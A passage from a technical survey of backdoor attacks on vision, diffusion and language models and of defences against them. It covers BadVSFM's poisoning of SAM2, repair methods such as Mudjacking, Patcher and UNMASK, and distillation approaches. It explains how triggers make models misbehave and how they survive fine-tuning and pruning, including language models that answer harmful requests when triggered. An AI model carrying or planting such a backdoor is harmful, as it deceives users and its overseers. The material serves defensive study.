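The mask loss combines binary cross-entropy, which scores each pixel separately and takes the average, with Dice loss, which measures the overlap between whole masks. With only one of them, attack success for box prompts fell from 92.2% to between 61% and 64%, probably because they are useful at different points in training. When the target mask is empty, the Dice loss simplifies to S / (S + ε), where S is the sum of the predicted pixel probabilities and ε is a small constant. If ε is 1, reducing S from 1,000 to 500 barely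 changes the loss, but reducing it from 1 to 0 lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0. Cross-entropy can shrink a large mask, and Dice can then remove the last few pixels, which matters when a single remaining pixel counts as a failure.

Ordinary fine-tuning of SAM2 on DAVIS took 98 minutes, and BadVSFM took 167. Most of the extra time went on running the frozen reference model. The additional 69 minutes is trivial for an attacker who plans to publish the resulting model.

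### Results with other triggers and models

The attack worked with all four triggers, though not equally well. These are the success rates on DAVIS:

| Trigger | Click | Box | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint texture | 95.3% | 94.1% | 66.1% |
| Plain patch | 93.0% | 92.2% | 48.3% |
| Slight warp | 85.5% | 87.0% | 43.6% |
| Frequency change | 64.9% | 52.2% | 26.3% |

The attack is least effective with mask prompts because they give SAM2 the object's exact outline in the first frame. But raising the poisoned share of the data from 5% to 15% increased the patch trigger's success rate with mask prompts to 74.3%.

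The patch worked about equally well in any part of the frame. A leaf, a traffic cone or a baseball also worked as a trigger, with success rates above 91% for click prompts, although the researchers inserted these objects digitally. Making SAM2 draw a particular wrong mask was harder. When the target was a circle in the middle of the frame, the predicted mask overlapped it by an average of only 42% with clicks and 15% with mask prompts.

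BadVSFM also worked on four models related to SAM2, including two for medical images and one small enough to run on a phone.

### How much clean behaviour survived

The paper describes clean performance as largely preserved, but this is mostly in comparison with ordinary poisoning. Performance looks worse when compared with the clean model. The next table adds a second quality score, J&F, which is the average of mask overlap and outline accuracy. Both attacks use the patch trigger on DAVIS.

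| Prompt | Score | Clean model | Ordinary poisoning | BadVSFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | J&F | 0.526 | 0.368 | 0.377 |
| Click | mIoU | 0.642 | 0.548 | 0.556 |
| Box | J&F | 0.729 | 0.579 | 0.586 |
| Box | mIoU | 0.902 | 0.845 | 0.852 |
| Mask | J&F | 0.740 | 0.638 | 0.643 |
| Mask | mIoU | 0.909 | 0.891 | 0.895 |

BadVSFM lowered J&F by 28% with click prompts, 20% with boxes and 13% with masks, though mIoU for masks hardly changed. On LVOS, a set of longer videos, J&F fell less, from 0.474 to 0.432 for clicks and from 0.829 to 0.827 for masks.

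The gap between the two scores suggests that outlines suffered most. If the overlap part of J&F equals the reported mIoU, the outline score for clicks fell from about 0.41 to 0.20. However, the researchers may not have used the J&F formula printed in the paper, because it can never give a value below mIoU and every reported value is lower. They may have used the standard DAVIS measure, which compares mask edges.

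BadVSFM's 0.008 mIoU advantage over ordinary poisoning is probably not meaningful. With loss weights between 0.5 and 2, mIoU for clicks stayed between 0.51 and 0.53. The default weights are within the tested range but gave 0.556 in the main test, so repeated runs seem to differ by more than 0.008. The benefit of the preservation losses is therefore that BadVSFM achieves a high attack success rate while harming clean performance no more than a failed attack does.

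*BadEncoder* kept clean accuracy within two points of the original, so a preservation loss can do much better than this. Segmentation is more sensitive than classification to small shifts in an embedding, which may move a dog's outline without changing the label "dog". SAM2's memory could add to the problem, because SAM2 uses its earlier masks when it processes later frames, while both preservation losses treat frames one at a time. Small errors may therefore build up, as they did in the world models that Riaño and colleagues attacked.

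A user with labelled videos and the original SAM2 could notice this drop in quality, but the drop would not show that the model has a backdoor, since careless fine-tuning can also make a model worse.

### Five defences that did not work

The researchers tried fine-tuning, pruning, Spectral Signatures, STRIP and a more recent method called PGBD on the model with the patch trigger. Fine-tuning ran for ten passes through 1%, 5% or 10% of the clean training data. Pruning removed 5, 15 or 30 channels from the last convolutional layer.

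| Defence | ASR, click | ASR, box | ASR, mask | Clean mIoU, click | Clean mIoU, box | Clean mIoU, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 92.2% | 48.3% | 0.556 | 0.852 | 0.895 |
| Fine-tuning, 1% | 97.4% | 90.8% | 49.3% | 0.655 | 0.860 | 0.891 |
| Fine-tuning, 5% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 44.4% | 0.778 | 0.810 | 0.886 |
| Fine-tuning, 10% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 44.1% | 0.784 | 0.804 | 0.885 |
| Pruning, 5 channels | 91.5% | 92.3% | 46.7% | 0.544 | 0.850 | 0.894 |
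| Pruning, 15 channels | 92.9% | 92.3% | 47.7% | 0.537 | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Pruning, 30 channels | 98.2% | 96.6% | 42.4% | 0.538 | 0.843 | 0.888 |
| Spectral Signatures | 97.9% | 88.8% | 53.2% | 0.820 | 0.866 | 0.890 |
| STRIP | 97.9% | 92.2% | 53.0% | 0.834 | 0.876 | 0.891 |
| PGBD | 91.5% | 91.9% | 45.3% | 0.544 | 0.847 | 0.895 |

No defence lowered attack success by more than six percentage points. Fine-tuning on 10% of the data improved clean masks for click prompts but worsened them for box prompts, and it made the backdoor slightly more reliable with both. A developer who tested only click prompts would have seen much better clean masks and might have assumed the repair had worked.

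According to the formula from Zhan and colleagues, clean training should weaken a backdoor when the gradients oppose each other. BadVSFM had opposing gradients, but fine-tuning did not weaken it. The two results do not strictly conflict, because the formula covers only one small update and the researchers measured gradients only in the encoder.

Fine-tuning did help against the attacks in *Poisoning the Pixels*. The paper also used ten passes through 10% of the clean data, but on a model that labels every pixel in street scenes. Fine-tuning cut the share of car pixels that a trigger turned into "road" from 94% to 53%, which is still a poor repair but far better than any result in the SAM2 test. This may be because BadVSFM trains the encoder directly, though the two tests also use different models and scores.

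Their results for the other defences were closer to those on SAM2. Pruning had almost no effect. STRIP caught at most 11% of triggered images, probably because these triggers change only some of the pixels, so averaging entropy over the whole image hides the effect.

Some of the SAM2 figures look doubtful. Clean mIoU for clicks was 0.834 after STRIP, compared with 0.642 for the clean model, although STRIP only rejects inputs and cannot improve masks. The higher score may come from a different selection of frames. For clicks, PGBD's attack success rate, mIoU and J&F are identical to those for pruning five channels, which suggests a copying error. PGBD's results for box and mask prompts are different but equally poor.

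**PGBD.** There is also a reason to expect PGBD to struggle with SAM2. A, Samavedam and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense*, designed it for image classifiers. The defender averages the activations of clean pictures in each class to get a prototype P, then fine-tunes the classifier with:

loss = classification loss + λ × cos(f(x) − P_c, P_t − P_c)

Here f(x) is the activation of a clean picture, c is its correct class and t is the attacker's target class, which the defender can estimate with Neural Cleanse. The cosine is high when the activation is shifted from the prototype of its own class towards the target's prototype. If the "cat" prototype is at (0, 0) and the "truck" prototype is at (10, 0), a cat picture with its activation at (1, 0) gets the full penalty and one at (0, 1) gets none. Training therefore discourages the shift from "cat" towards "truck" that a trigger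 causes.

On a classifier of small photographs with a patch trigger, this cut attack success from 88.9% to 0.8%, and clean accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 90.7%. On a face-recognition model with sunglasses as the trigger, attack success fell from 86.2% to 5.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to 71.7%. A variant of PGBD treats each class as the target in turn, so the defender doesn't have to identify the target class.

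SAM2 has no classes, so PGBD has no "cat" prototype to compute and no target class to move away from. The researchers had to adapt the method, and the adapted version's failure is only weak evidence about how well PGBD works on classifiers.

### What nobody tried on BadVSFM

The five defences do not include trigger inversion, which may work against this attack. BadVSFM pulls all triggered frames towards one embedding, and DECREE inverts triggers by searching for a small pattern that makes different images' embeddings alike. The faint-texture trigger is a square with sides 18% as long as the frame's shorter side, so it covers at most 3.2% of the frame, below DECREE's 10% threshold for flagging a pattern. The warp and frequency triggers alter the whole frame and would probably escape detection. DECREE would also need some adaptation for SAM2's more detailed embeddings.

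The researchers also did not compare the suspect model with the published SAM2 weights. BadVSFM changes only the image encoder and the decoder, so the other components should match the original exactly. Finding changes in only those two components would not prove an attack, because honest developers sometimes train the same two, as they did for BioSAM2, a medical version. A defender could still use the original to search for inputs on which the two encoders disagree, as AMDET does for text.

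A third option is to repair the suspect encoder, using the original as a reference model. This may work, since the attack hardly worked in the stage ablation when the encoder was unchanged. If the repair gave triggered frames normal embeddings again, the decoder should produce normal masks from them. But matching the original only on clean frames might not restore those embeddings, as the two-weight example illustrates.

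### RePAIR: correcting pixels without changing the weights

*RePAIR* (Brosch and Maag, 2026) defends segmentation models that give every pixel a label from a fixed list, such as "car" or "road". It relies on the observation that a backdoor can change the final label while the model's internal features still resemble the correct class.

Suppose a model normally gives a pixel on a car a probability of 0.8 for "car" and 0.1 for "road". Brosch and Maag describe the attack as moving an amount ξ from one to the other. The label changes once ξ exceeds half the gap, which is 0.35 here. With ξ = 0.4, "car" falls to 0.4 and "road" rises to 0.5. RePAIR tries to reverse this movement:

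1. Run the model on unlabelled images, some of which may contain the trigger. Look for a pair of classes where the internal features often indicate one and the final label is the other.
2. Discard images whose features look unreliable, and use the rest as references. If fewer than 24 remain or they cover too few classes, make no repairs.
3. For each new image, find pixels with the same mismatch.
4. Move those pixels' features towards reference features for the correct class, and run the rest of the network again. If necessary, also adjust the scores for the two classes.
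5. Cancel any change that creates the attacker's label outside the selected pixels.

The model's weights never change, and the defender needs neither the trigger nor labelled data. Brosch and Maag prove a bound on the attacks that remain:

ASR after repair ≤ ASR before × [m + (1 − m) × u] + n

RePAIR fails to select a share m of the successfully attacked pixels. Of those it selects, a share u keep the attacker's label, and n covers pixels that acquire this label only because of the repair. If the original attack success rate is 90%, m is 5%, u is 2% and n is zero, at most 6.2% of attacks can still succeed.

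They tested eight attacks on street scenes. On DeepLabV3+, a convolutional model, repair reduced attack success rates from 61–97% to 0.5–7.9%. On SegFormer, a transformer, no attack's success rate exceeded 0.54% after repair. Average clean mIoU rose slightly on DeepLabV3+, from 73.3% to 74.5%, but fell from 75.8% to 72.3% on SegFormer. On a second dataset, where most of each picture is unlabelled background, attack success rates on DeepLabV3+ were still as high as 19.7% after repair.

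Even the mIoU for triggered images excludes the attacked pixels, so these scores do not show how many of the missing cars RePAIR restored.

RePAIR in its present form would not work on SAM2, because it needs a fixed list of classes. BadVSFM also attacks the internal evidence that RePAIR depends on. If the encoder gave every triggered frame exactly the same embedding, that embedding would contain no information about the dog, and no correction to the decoder's output could recover the dog's outline from the current frame. Some evidence might survive in the encoder's earlier layers or in SAM2's memory of clean frames. If none did, the defender would have to repair the encoder.

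## Patching an encoder with its own earlier version as the reference

A defender who wants to repair SAM2 can download the original release and use it as the reference model. If a suspect model has no clean original, for example because an attacker poisoned the first version's training data, the defender can instead use a frozen copy of the suspect model as the reference, since its outputs on clean inputs are normal.

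*Mudjacking* uses this idea to repair encoders. In its scenario, a company hosts an encoder as an online service, and customers train their own classifiers on the embeddings. The company learns of the backdoor only when a customer reports a mistake.

An encoder has no labels and the company cannot see the customer's classifier, so the customer reports an error by sending two inputs of the same class, one that the classifier got wrong and one that it got right. For the white-square backdoor, these might be a cat photograph with the square, which the classifier labelled "truck", and an ordinary cat photograph. The two should have similar embeddings, and the company can confirm that they do not.

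### Finding the trigger in the reported picture

Correcting one picture is not enough, since the attacker can put the square on any other. The company first has to work out which part of the picture caused the mistake. It starts by measuring how far apart the two embeddings are:

dissimilarity = 1 − sim(h(x_b), h(x_r))

Here h is the suspect encoder, x_b is the picture that failed, x_r is the correct one and sim is cosine similarity. The company covers one small region of x_b at a time and recalculates the dissimilarity. In an invented example, covering the white square lowers it from 0.9 to 0.2, and covering an ear lowers it to 0.88. The drop is the region's attribution score, so the square scores 0.7 and the ear 0.02. K-means clustering then divides the pixels into high-scoring and low-scoring groups, and the company treats the high-scoring group as the trigger.

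The repair depends on how much of the real trigger this step recovers. The method of covering regions recovered most of it, and 2.4% of attacks still worked after the repair. Two attribution methods recovered only part of it, and 11.9% and 13.6% of attacks still worked.

### Three losses

The company then trains a new encoder, h′, which starts as a copy of h. It minimises the sum of three losses:

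- effectiveness loss = −sim(h′(x_b), h′(x_r))
- locality loss = −average of sim(h′(x), h(x)) over clean inputs x
- generalizability loss = −average of sim(h′(x ⊕ t), h′(x)) over clean inputs x

Here x ⊕ t is the input x with the recovered trigger t added. The effectiveness loss corrects the reported picture, and the generalizability loss trains the encoder to ignore the trigger on other pictures. The locality loss is a preservation loss with the suspect encoder as the reference. The clean inputs need no labels. The last two losses can each be weighted, and the researchers set both weights to 1.

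In the main test, they used 50,000 clean images to repair a small encoder backdoored by *BadEncoder*'s attack. They then trained an STL10 classifier on the repaired encoder.

| Repair | Reported picture corrected | Clean accuracy | ASR | Accuracy on triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 76.46% | 99.82% | 0.10% |
| Fine-tuning on the reported pair | Yes | 69.61% | 40.57% | 32.50% |
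| Unlearning | Yes | 70.02% | 34.57% | 32.12% |
| Fine-pruning | No | 71.92% | 6.65% | 61.97% |
| Mudjacking | Yes | 76.59% | 2.39% | 73.38% |

The repair restored most of the correct answers on triggered pictures, leaving accuracy only about three points below clean accuracy. The comparison favours Mudjacking somewhat, because none of the other methods used the recovered trigger. In this comparison, unlearning also trains the embeddings of the reported pair to match, but it limits the sum of the absolute changes in the weights.

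Removing the losses one at a time shows what each contributes:

| Loss removed | Reported picture corrected | Clean accuracy | ASR | Accuracy on triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 76.59% | 2.39% | 73.38% |
| Effectiveness | No | 76.70% | 2.65% | 72.97% |
| Locality | Yes | 48.50% | 7.10% | 45.61% |
| Generalizability | Yes | 76.70% | 26.49% | 50.57% |

Without the locality loss, clean accuracy fell by 28 points, about as much as in *BadEncoder* when the attacker left out the preservation loss. The cause is similar, since an encoder could minimise the other two losses by giving every picture the same embedding. The attack success rate was 7.10%, so measuring that alone would have suggested that the defence worked.

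The effectiveness loss contributed little except for the reported picture itself. A company that had found the trigger could probably manage without it.

### Limiting the weights or limiting the outputs

A common alternative to a preservation loss is to limit how far the weights can move from their original values, since a model with nearly the same weights should behave in nearly the same way. Besides the limit that unlearning uses, the researchers tried two others with fine-tuning on the reported pair. One capped the total distance across all the weights at 0.01, and the other capped each weight's change at 0.01.

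Fine-tuning on the pair minimises only the effectiveness loss. Mudjacking without its generalizability loss minimises both that loss and the locality loss, so it shows the effect of limiting outputs instead. None of these four methods uses the recovered trigger.

| Limit added to the effectiveness loss | Clean accuracy | ASR | Accuracy on triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.61% | 40.57% | 32.50% |
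| Total weight change | 72.05% | 55.90% | 24.31% |
| Change in each weight | 70.04% | 41.79% | 30.61% |
| Change in clean outputs (locality loss) | 76.70% | 26.49% | 50.57% |

Limiting the total weight change saved some clean accuracy but left more of the backdoor. Limiting the change in outputs improved both clean accuracy and backdoor removal. A different threshold would probably not have made the weight limits work as well, since a tighter one brings the result closer to the unrepaired encoder and a looser one brings it closer to unrestricted fine-tuning. However, the locality loss requires a collection of clean images, which the weight limits do not.

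The two-weight example shows why it is better to limit the outputs. The backdoored model has weights (1, 5). Suppose the failed input has a = 2 with the trigger, and the correct one has a = 3 without it. Their outputs are 2·w1 + w2 and 3·w1, so the squared difference is (w2 − w1)². The table shows where training ends under each rule.

| Limit | Final weights | Clean output for a = 2 (should be 2) | Amount the trigger adds |
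|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 3) | 6 | 3 |
| Total weight change of at most 1 | (1.7, 4.3) | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Clean outputs must match the original | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |

The weight limit restricts w1 and w2 equally, although only w1 affects clean outputs. Removing the backdoor requires moving w2 by 5, which a tight limit prevents, while even a small change to w1 damages clean outputs. The preservation loss penalises changes to w1 but not to w2.

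The trigger still adds 1 in the last row because training has made the outputs of the two reported inputs equal, even though their contents differ. The generalizability loss avoids this problem by comparing each input with a triggered version of itself. In this model, that loss equals w2², so minimizing it together with the locality loss gives (1, 0), the clean model.

### Repairing only the classifier

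A customer who cannot wait for the company to fix the encoder might try to correct only their own classifier. When the researchers fine-tuned the STL10 classifier on its training data plus the reported picture, clean accuracy was 76.54% and the attack success rate fell to 0.44%. But accuracy on triggered pictures was only 11.14%, so the attacker could still make the classifier mislabel nearly nine in ten pictures.

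Fine-tuning on correctly labelled pictures containing the exact trigger raised this accuracy to 58.91%, compared with 73.38% for the repaired encoder. The backdoored embeddings evidently still held some information about the original object, but not enough for a full repair. Every other customer would have to do the same work.

Repairing the encoder is not entirely free for customers either. Its clean embeddings shift slightly, so they may need to retrain their classifiers.

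### CLIP and the choice of clean data

The company that hosts a model may not have its training data. OpenAI never published the 400 million image–text pairs used to train CLIP, so the researchers repaired a backdoored CLIP with 50,000 pictures (0.0125% as many examples) from ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs.

| Task | Clean accuracy before | After | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy on triggered inputs after |
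|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 (objects) | 96.70% | 95.65% | 99.92% | 0.42% | 95.06% |
| House numbers | 69.93% | 73.35% | 100% | 3.48% | 69.13% |

These figures are for classifiers trained on the repaired encoder. A zero-shot classifier would be a harder test because its text embeddings are fixed. The two tasks also cover only a small part of what people use CLIP for. Accuracy on house numbers shifted here as it did after *BadEncoder*'s attack.

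For the small encoder, the attack success rate ended between 2.4% and 2.7% whether the clean images came from CIFAR10, STL10 or ImageNet. The choice probably made little difference because all three datasets are varied. A company with only photographs of shoes could preserve the encoder's performance on shoes but damage it on other subjects, such as cats.

The method also worked on text encoders with a rare trigger word. Attack success rates were still between 17% and 24% after the repair, but the classifiers made mistakes on about 20% of clean texts. Because the tasks had only two classes, any ordinary mistake on a triggered text counted as a success for the attacker.

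### What an attacker can exploit

Mudjacking adds the recovered trigger to clean pictures at the position where it appeared in the report. An attacker can evade this by training the encoder to respond to the trigger anywhere. Against such a backdoor, the repair left an attack success rate of 41.43%. Placing the trigger at random positions during the repair reduced the rate to 3.50%. Random placement worked almost as well as the original method against a fixed trigger, so a company would lose little by always using it.

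Other attacks exploit the need to find the trigger from one picture:

- **Several triggers.** With two coloured squares, either of which worked, the first report left 38.42% of attacks successful. A second report, showing the other square, reduced this to 2.32%. An encoder with ten separate triggers might need ten reports.
- **A faint pattern over the whole image.** The attribution method could not recover it, and the attack success rate fell only from 83.14% to 59.82%. When the researchers supplied the exact pattern, the rate fell to 7.35%, so the training worked and the localisation was at fault.

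Repeated repairs slightly lowered clean accuracy, from 76.46% to 74.88% after three reports in a row. If each repair uses the previous repaired version as its reference, small errors can accumulate, so a company might do better to keep the first version as a permanent reference for clean inputs.

The method also assumes that customers report honestly. Suppose a violence filter uses the encoder, and a dishonest customer sends the company two photographs of the same man, one with a knife in his hand and one without, and says they belong to the same class. The attribution step would probably select the knife as the trigger, and the company would then train its encoder to ignore knives. The researchers leave attacks by malicious customers to future work. As a precaution, a person could check the recovered trigger before training starts.

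Someone must also notice a failure first. This is plausible when a model labels a cat as a truck, but less so when the backdoor lets one violent picture through a filter.

### Image generators

*Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) repairs diffusion models without needing a reported failure. These image generators start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture appears. In the attacks studied, adding a pattern to the starting noise makes the model produce one particular picture, whatever the rest of the noise contains.

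Such a backdoor works by shifting the model's output in proportion to the trigger at each step. Elijah therefore searches for a pattern τ that minimises:

‖average of M(ε + τ) − λτ‖

M(ε) is the noise that the model predicts when it receives random noise ε at the first step, and λ is 0.5. If pictures generated with the resulting pattern are unusually alike, Elijah treats the model as backdoored and repairs it. The repair freezes a copy of the suspect model, M_f, and minimises three losses:

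- removal loss = average of ‖M(ε + τ) − M_f(ε)‖
- preservation loss = average of ‖M(ε) − M_f(ε)‖
- the ordinary training loss on clean pictures

The removal loss resembles Mudjacking's generalizability loss, but takes its target from the frozen copy instead of the model being trained. An and colleagues explain that if both outputs could change, training might shift the clean output towards the backdoored one.

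The first two losses disabled the real trigger within 20 updates, but a new search then found a different pattern that still produced the attacker's picture. Longer training might have removed this pattern too while somewhat reducing picture quality, so An and colleagues added the third loss. It uses clean pictures, which the suspect model can generate itself because its normal output is still good. These synthetic pictures worked as well as 10% of the real training data.

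Elijah reduced attack success by an average of 99% across the tested attacks. FID, a measure of how much generated pictures differ from real ones, rose by an average of 3%. Fine-tuning on clean data alone left the attack success rate close to 100%. Elijah depends on its search, and *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the search becomes inefficient for more difficult trigger patterns.

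Elijah's search also does not suit triggers in a written prompt. For these, *Sealing The Backdoor* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method that requires the defender to know at least part of the trigger. The suspect model receives a clean prompt, and a copy receives the same prompt with the trigger added. Training makes the copy match the suspect model's predicted noise and its attention maps, which link words to parts of the picture.

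This method has no separate loss term for preserving clean behaviour. In the two-weight example, training on one triggered input to match the clean output led to the weights (−1, 4), which damaged clean behaviour. With two triggered inputs, a = 2 and a = 3, only the weights (1, 0) match both clean outputs. Varied prompts can therefore protect clean behaviour even when every training input contains the trigger.

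The best versions removed a coloured patch from all 100 test pictures and a black-and-white style from 93 of 100, but no single version achieved both. Matching the predicted noise alone removed the patch from 97 and the style from 90, so using the attention maps as well helped only a little. The image-quality scores did not fall.

### Language models

*Patcher* applies the Mudjacking approach to language models whose trigger makes them answer harmful requests. The defender starts with one prompt and the harmful answer it produced, without a second, correct example. To find the trigger, Patcher calculates how sensitive the answer's probability is to each token in the prompt:

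saliency of token i = length of the gradient of −log P(answer | prompt) with respect to the token's embedding

K-means again separates high scores from low ones. In the main tests, 81% to 91% of the tokens it selected belonged to the trigger.

The defender then inserts these tokens into harmful prompts and trains the model to refuse them, using a frozen copy of the backdoored model as the reference. Two KL divergence terms keep the trained model's outputs close to the reference's, one on harmless prompts and the other on harmful prompts without the trigger, which the backdoored model already refuses. With 150 prompts of each kind, the attack success rate on Llama fell from above 90% to at most 5% in every test.

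The researchers also varied the method against five attacks on a Llama model that classified film reviews:

| Version | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0–1% | 92–94% |
| No prompts with the trigger | 88–96% | 92–93% |
| No KL terms | 1–5% | 49% |
| "L2-style" penalty instead of the KL terms | 0–2% | 49% |

An L2 penalty normally limits how much a model's weights change. If this one did, this is a second case in which limiting outputs worked and limiting weights did not, although a stronger penalty might have worked better. Accuracy was 49% for all five attacks in both of the last two versions. The task has only two possible answers, so the model may have given the same one to every review.

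They also adapted Mudjacking to these models. The average attack success rate after patching was 48%, which fell to 25% when they gave Mudjacking the exact trigger. Poor localisation therefore explains about half of the remaining attack success. The rest is probably due to Mudjacking's training objective, which was designed for embeddings, not refusals.

In November 2026, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, removed the need for a reported failure. Their method, UNMASK, checks every prompt as it arrives and gives each token a score:

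suspicion = influence × m / (m + c)

Influence measures how much the predicted answer changes when a blank replaces the token. The model gives the token probability c when the rest of the prompt is visible and m when the whole prompt is blank. In "sort this list", the other words make "list" more likely, so c might be 0.3 and m 0.001, and the fraction m/(c + m) is close to zero. A trigger such as "Please" in the middle of a coding request fits its surroundings less well, so c might be 0.005 and m 0.02, which makes the fraction 0.8.

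UNMASK detected 99.3% of triggered prompts at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones, compared with 54.8% for the best of the older methods that Wang and colleagues adapted.

After UNMASK finds a trigger, a frozen copy of the backdoored model makes predictions on 512 unlabelled clean prompts. A second copy is then trained to make the same predictions when the trigger is added to those prompts. Without the trigger, the two copies would already agree, because they start out identical. This training reduced the average attack success rate from 95% to 1% and largely preserved clean performance. The tests included ShadowMask, a backdoor that Cao and colleagues designed to survive ordinary clean training.

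## Distilling a suspect model into a clean one

Mudjacking and UNMASK first find the trigger and then train on inputs that contain it. Distillation may remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. In distillation, one model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs or internal activations of another (the teacher). If training uses only clean inputs, nothing activates the teacher's backdoor, so the student might learn only the useful behaviour.

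Whether distillation removes the backdoor depends on the student's initial weights. In the two-weight example, suppose a student is trained to match the outputs of the backdoored model, which has weights (1, 5), on clean inputs. Like the preservation loss, this training changes only w1. A student that starts as a copy of the teacher therefore stays at (1, 5). One that starts from small random weights, such as (0.3, 0.1), ends at (1, 0.1), and the trigger then adds only 0.1 to its output.

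In *BeDKD*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried ordinary distillation, with a student copied from the teacher, on BERT, a language model older and much smaller than today's chatbots. They had trained it to classify film reviews. Across six kinds of trigger, distillation lowered the average attack success rate only from 95.95% to 92.91%. A defender therefore needs a different teacher, a different student or some triggered inputs.

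### A fine-tuned copy as the teacher

*Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) introduced NAD, a method that repairs image classifiers using a different teacher, a copy of the suspect model. The defender fine-tunes the copy on a little clean data, freezes it and uses it to teach the original suspect model.

The student matches the teacher's attention maps, which show where in a picture a layer responds most strongly. They are not the attention weights that language models use. A layer in these classifiers has many channels, each with an activation at every position in the picture. NAD combines them by adding up the squares:

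attention at a position = sum over channels of (activation)²

If two channels have activations of 3 and 4 at the white square, for example, the map has a value of 25 there. The student then minimises:

classification loss + β × sum over layers of ‖teacher's map − student's map‖

NAD first divides each map by its overall length, so that only the pattern matters. It compares maps at three depths in the network.

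The main test covered six attacks on classifiers of small photographs and traffic signs. Each defence had 5% of the clean training data.

| Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.04% | 83.50% |
| Fine-pruning | 67.00% | 80.50% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 37.36% | 80.61% |
| NAD | 7.22% | 80.83% |

The student kept much less of the backdoor than fine-tuning alone leaves, even though its teacher was only a fine-tuned copy. Li and colleagues argue that an attention map sums all the channels, so matching it also affects channels that respond mainly to the trigger. This can work only for channels that clean images activate at least slightly, because the gradient of a squared activation is zero when the activation is zero.

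NAD worked much better with more clean data. With 1% of the training data, attacks still succeeded 35.93% of the time and accuracy fell by 4.69 points. With 20%, almost no attacks worked.

The defender also has to choose β. A larger value removes more of the backdoor, but one extreme setting cut accuracy by more than half. Li and colleagues suggest raising β until clean accuracy falls too far, which requires no knowledge of the trigger. In their tests, however, they set β separately for each attack, so a defender who does not know the attack might get worse results. Training for too long can make the student copy what remains of the teacher's backdoor, so Li and colleagues recommend stopping when accuracy on held-out clean pictures no longer improves.

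*Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a successor to NAD that also matches the relations between different attention maps. At best, it reduced attack success by 94.85% compared with NAD.

### Starting from a blank student

NAD's advantage over fine-tuning disappeared when researchers applied it to encoders. In *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) tested it on image encoders backdoored with BadEncoder, using 5% of the clean pretraining images. The average attack success rate was 21.60% for classifiers built on the fine-tuned teacher and rose to 27.50% for the distilled student.

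The next experiments used students that did not inherit the suspect encoder's weights. A blank student starts distillation with random weights. A warmed-up student also begins with random weights, but first trains on the clean images by itself. The table compares them on two attacks, BadEncoder and BASSL, which poisons only the pretraining images. The teacher is the fine-tuned encoder in each case, and the figures are averages over classifiers for traffic signs, house numbers and STL10.

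| Student | ASR, BadEncoder | Clean accuracy, BadEncoder | ASR, BASSL | Clean accuracy, BASSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 99.17% | 75.92% | 62.01% | 72.83% |
| Copy of the suspect encoder | 27.50% | 69.54% | 9.32% | 70.68% |
| Blank | 17.48% | 70.22% | 5.89% | 69.50% |
| Warmed-up | 15.27% | 68.81% | 8.87% | 70.20% |

With BadEncoder, both new students lost more of the backdoor than the copy did, as expected from the two-weight example. The differences were smaller with BASSL.

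Han, Song and colleagues prefer the warmed-up student. The blank one was slightly more accurate against BadEncoder in the table, but blank students depended heavily on a good teacher. When the teacher was a fine-pruned encoder, the traffic-sign classifier reached only 32.68% accuracy with a blank student, compared with 70.64% with a warmed-up one.

It is less clear which teacher is best. Fine-tuning produced the best encoder by itself, so the paper recommends it for the teacher. But with warmed-up students, the fine-pruned teacher did slightly better against BadEncoder, with an accuracy of 70.82% and an attack success rate of 15.01%. Two more complicated ways of cleaning the teacher did worse.

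In a comparison of six ways to match the student to its teacher, attention maps gave the best balance between accuracy (68.81%) and attack success (15.27%). Matching the activations directly was almost as good, with 68.33% accuracy and 15.94% attack success. Some of the other losses reduced accuracy much more, so attention maps are a reasonable choice but probably not essential.

Distillation worked less well on house numbers than on average. On that task, 28.53% of attacks succeeded with the warmed-up student and 51.71% with the copied student. Han, Song and colleagues blame the cluttered pictures, which often show several digits although only one is labelled. The copied student also did poorly against a large trigger, and 36.27% of attacks on STL10 still succeeded when the trigger was a white square of 15 by 15 pixels.

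### MIMIC

A blank student can also learn from the suspect encoder directly, without a fine-tuned teacher. Han, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, call their version MIMIC. The student trains on clean images and minimises L0 + λ1·L1 + λ2·L2:

- L0 is the cosine distance between the two encoders' embeddings of each clean image.
- L1 is the ordinary pretraining loss, which works like CleanCLIP's picture–picture loss.
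- L2 compares the two encoders' attention maps, as in NAD, but gives some layers more weight than others.

L0 and L1 together form the clone loss. In the two-weight example, a blank student trained with this loss would learn almost none of the backdoor, but in practice the clone loss alone left an attack success rate of 69.04%.

Han, Sun and colleagues attribute this to copying the whole embedding, which also copies some of the backdoor. This may happen because some clean images slightly resemble the trigger. If a photograph has a bright corner, for example, the suspect encoder may move its embedding slightly towards the target, and the student will learn to do the same.

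The attention loss is meant to solve this problem. MIMIC estimates the mutual information between each layer's output and the final embedding (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) and gives more weight to layers that share more. Han, Sun and colleagues prove that the last layer shares the most, and conclude that it holds most of the useful knowledge. But the proof applies to any network whose layers run in sequence, including a backdoored one, so it does not show that the last layer is free of the backdoor. It is also unclear why attention maps from the backdoored teacher should make the student safer, although they did in the tests.

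The next table shows averages over six combinations of pretraining data and task, all with BadEncoder's backdoor. Each defence had 2,000 clean images, which is 4% of the pretraining data for the CIFAR10 encoders.

| Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.67% | 76.30% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 17.54% | 68.17% |
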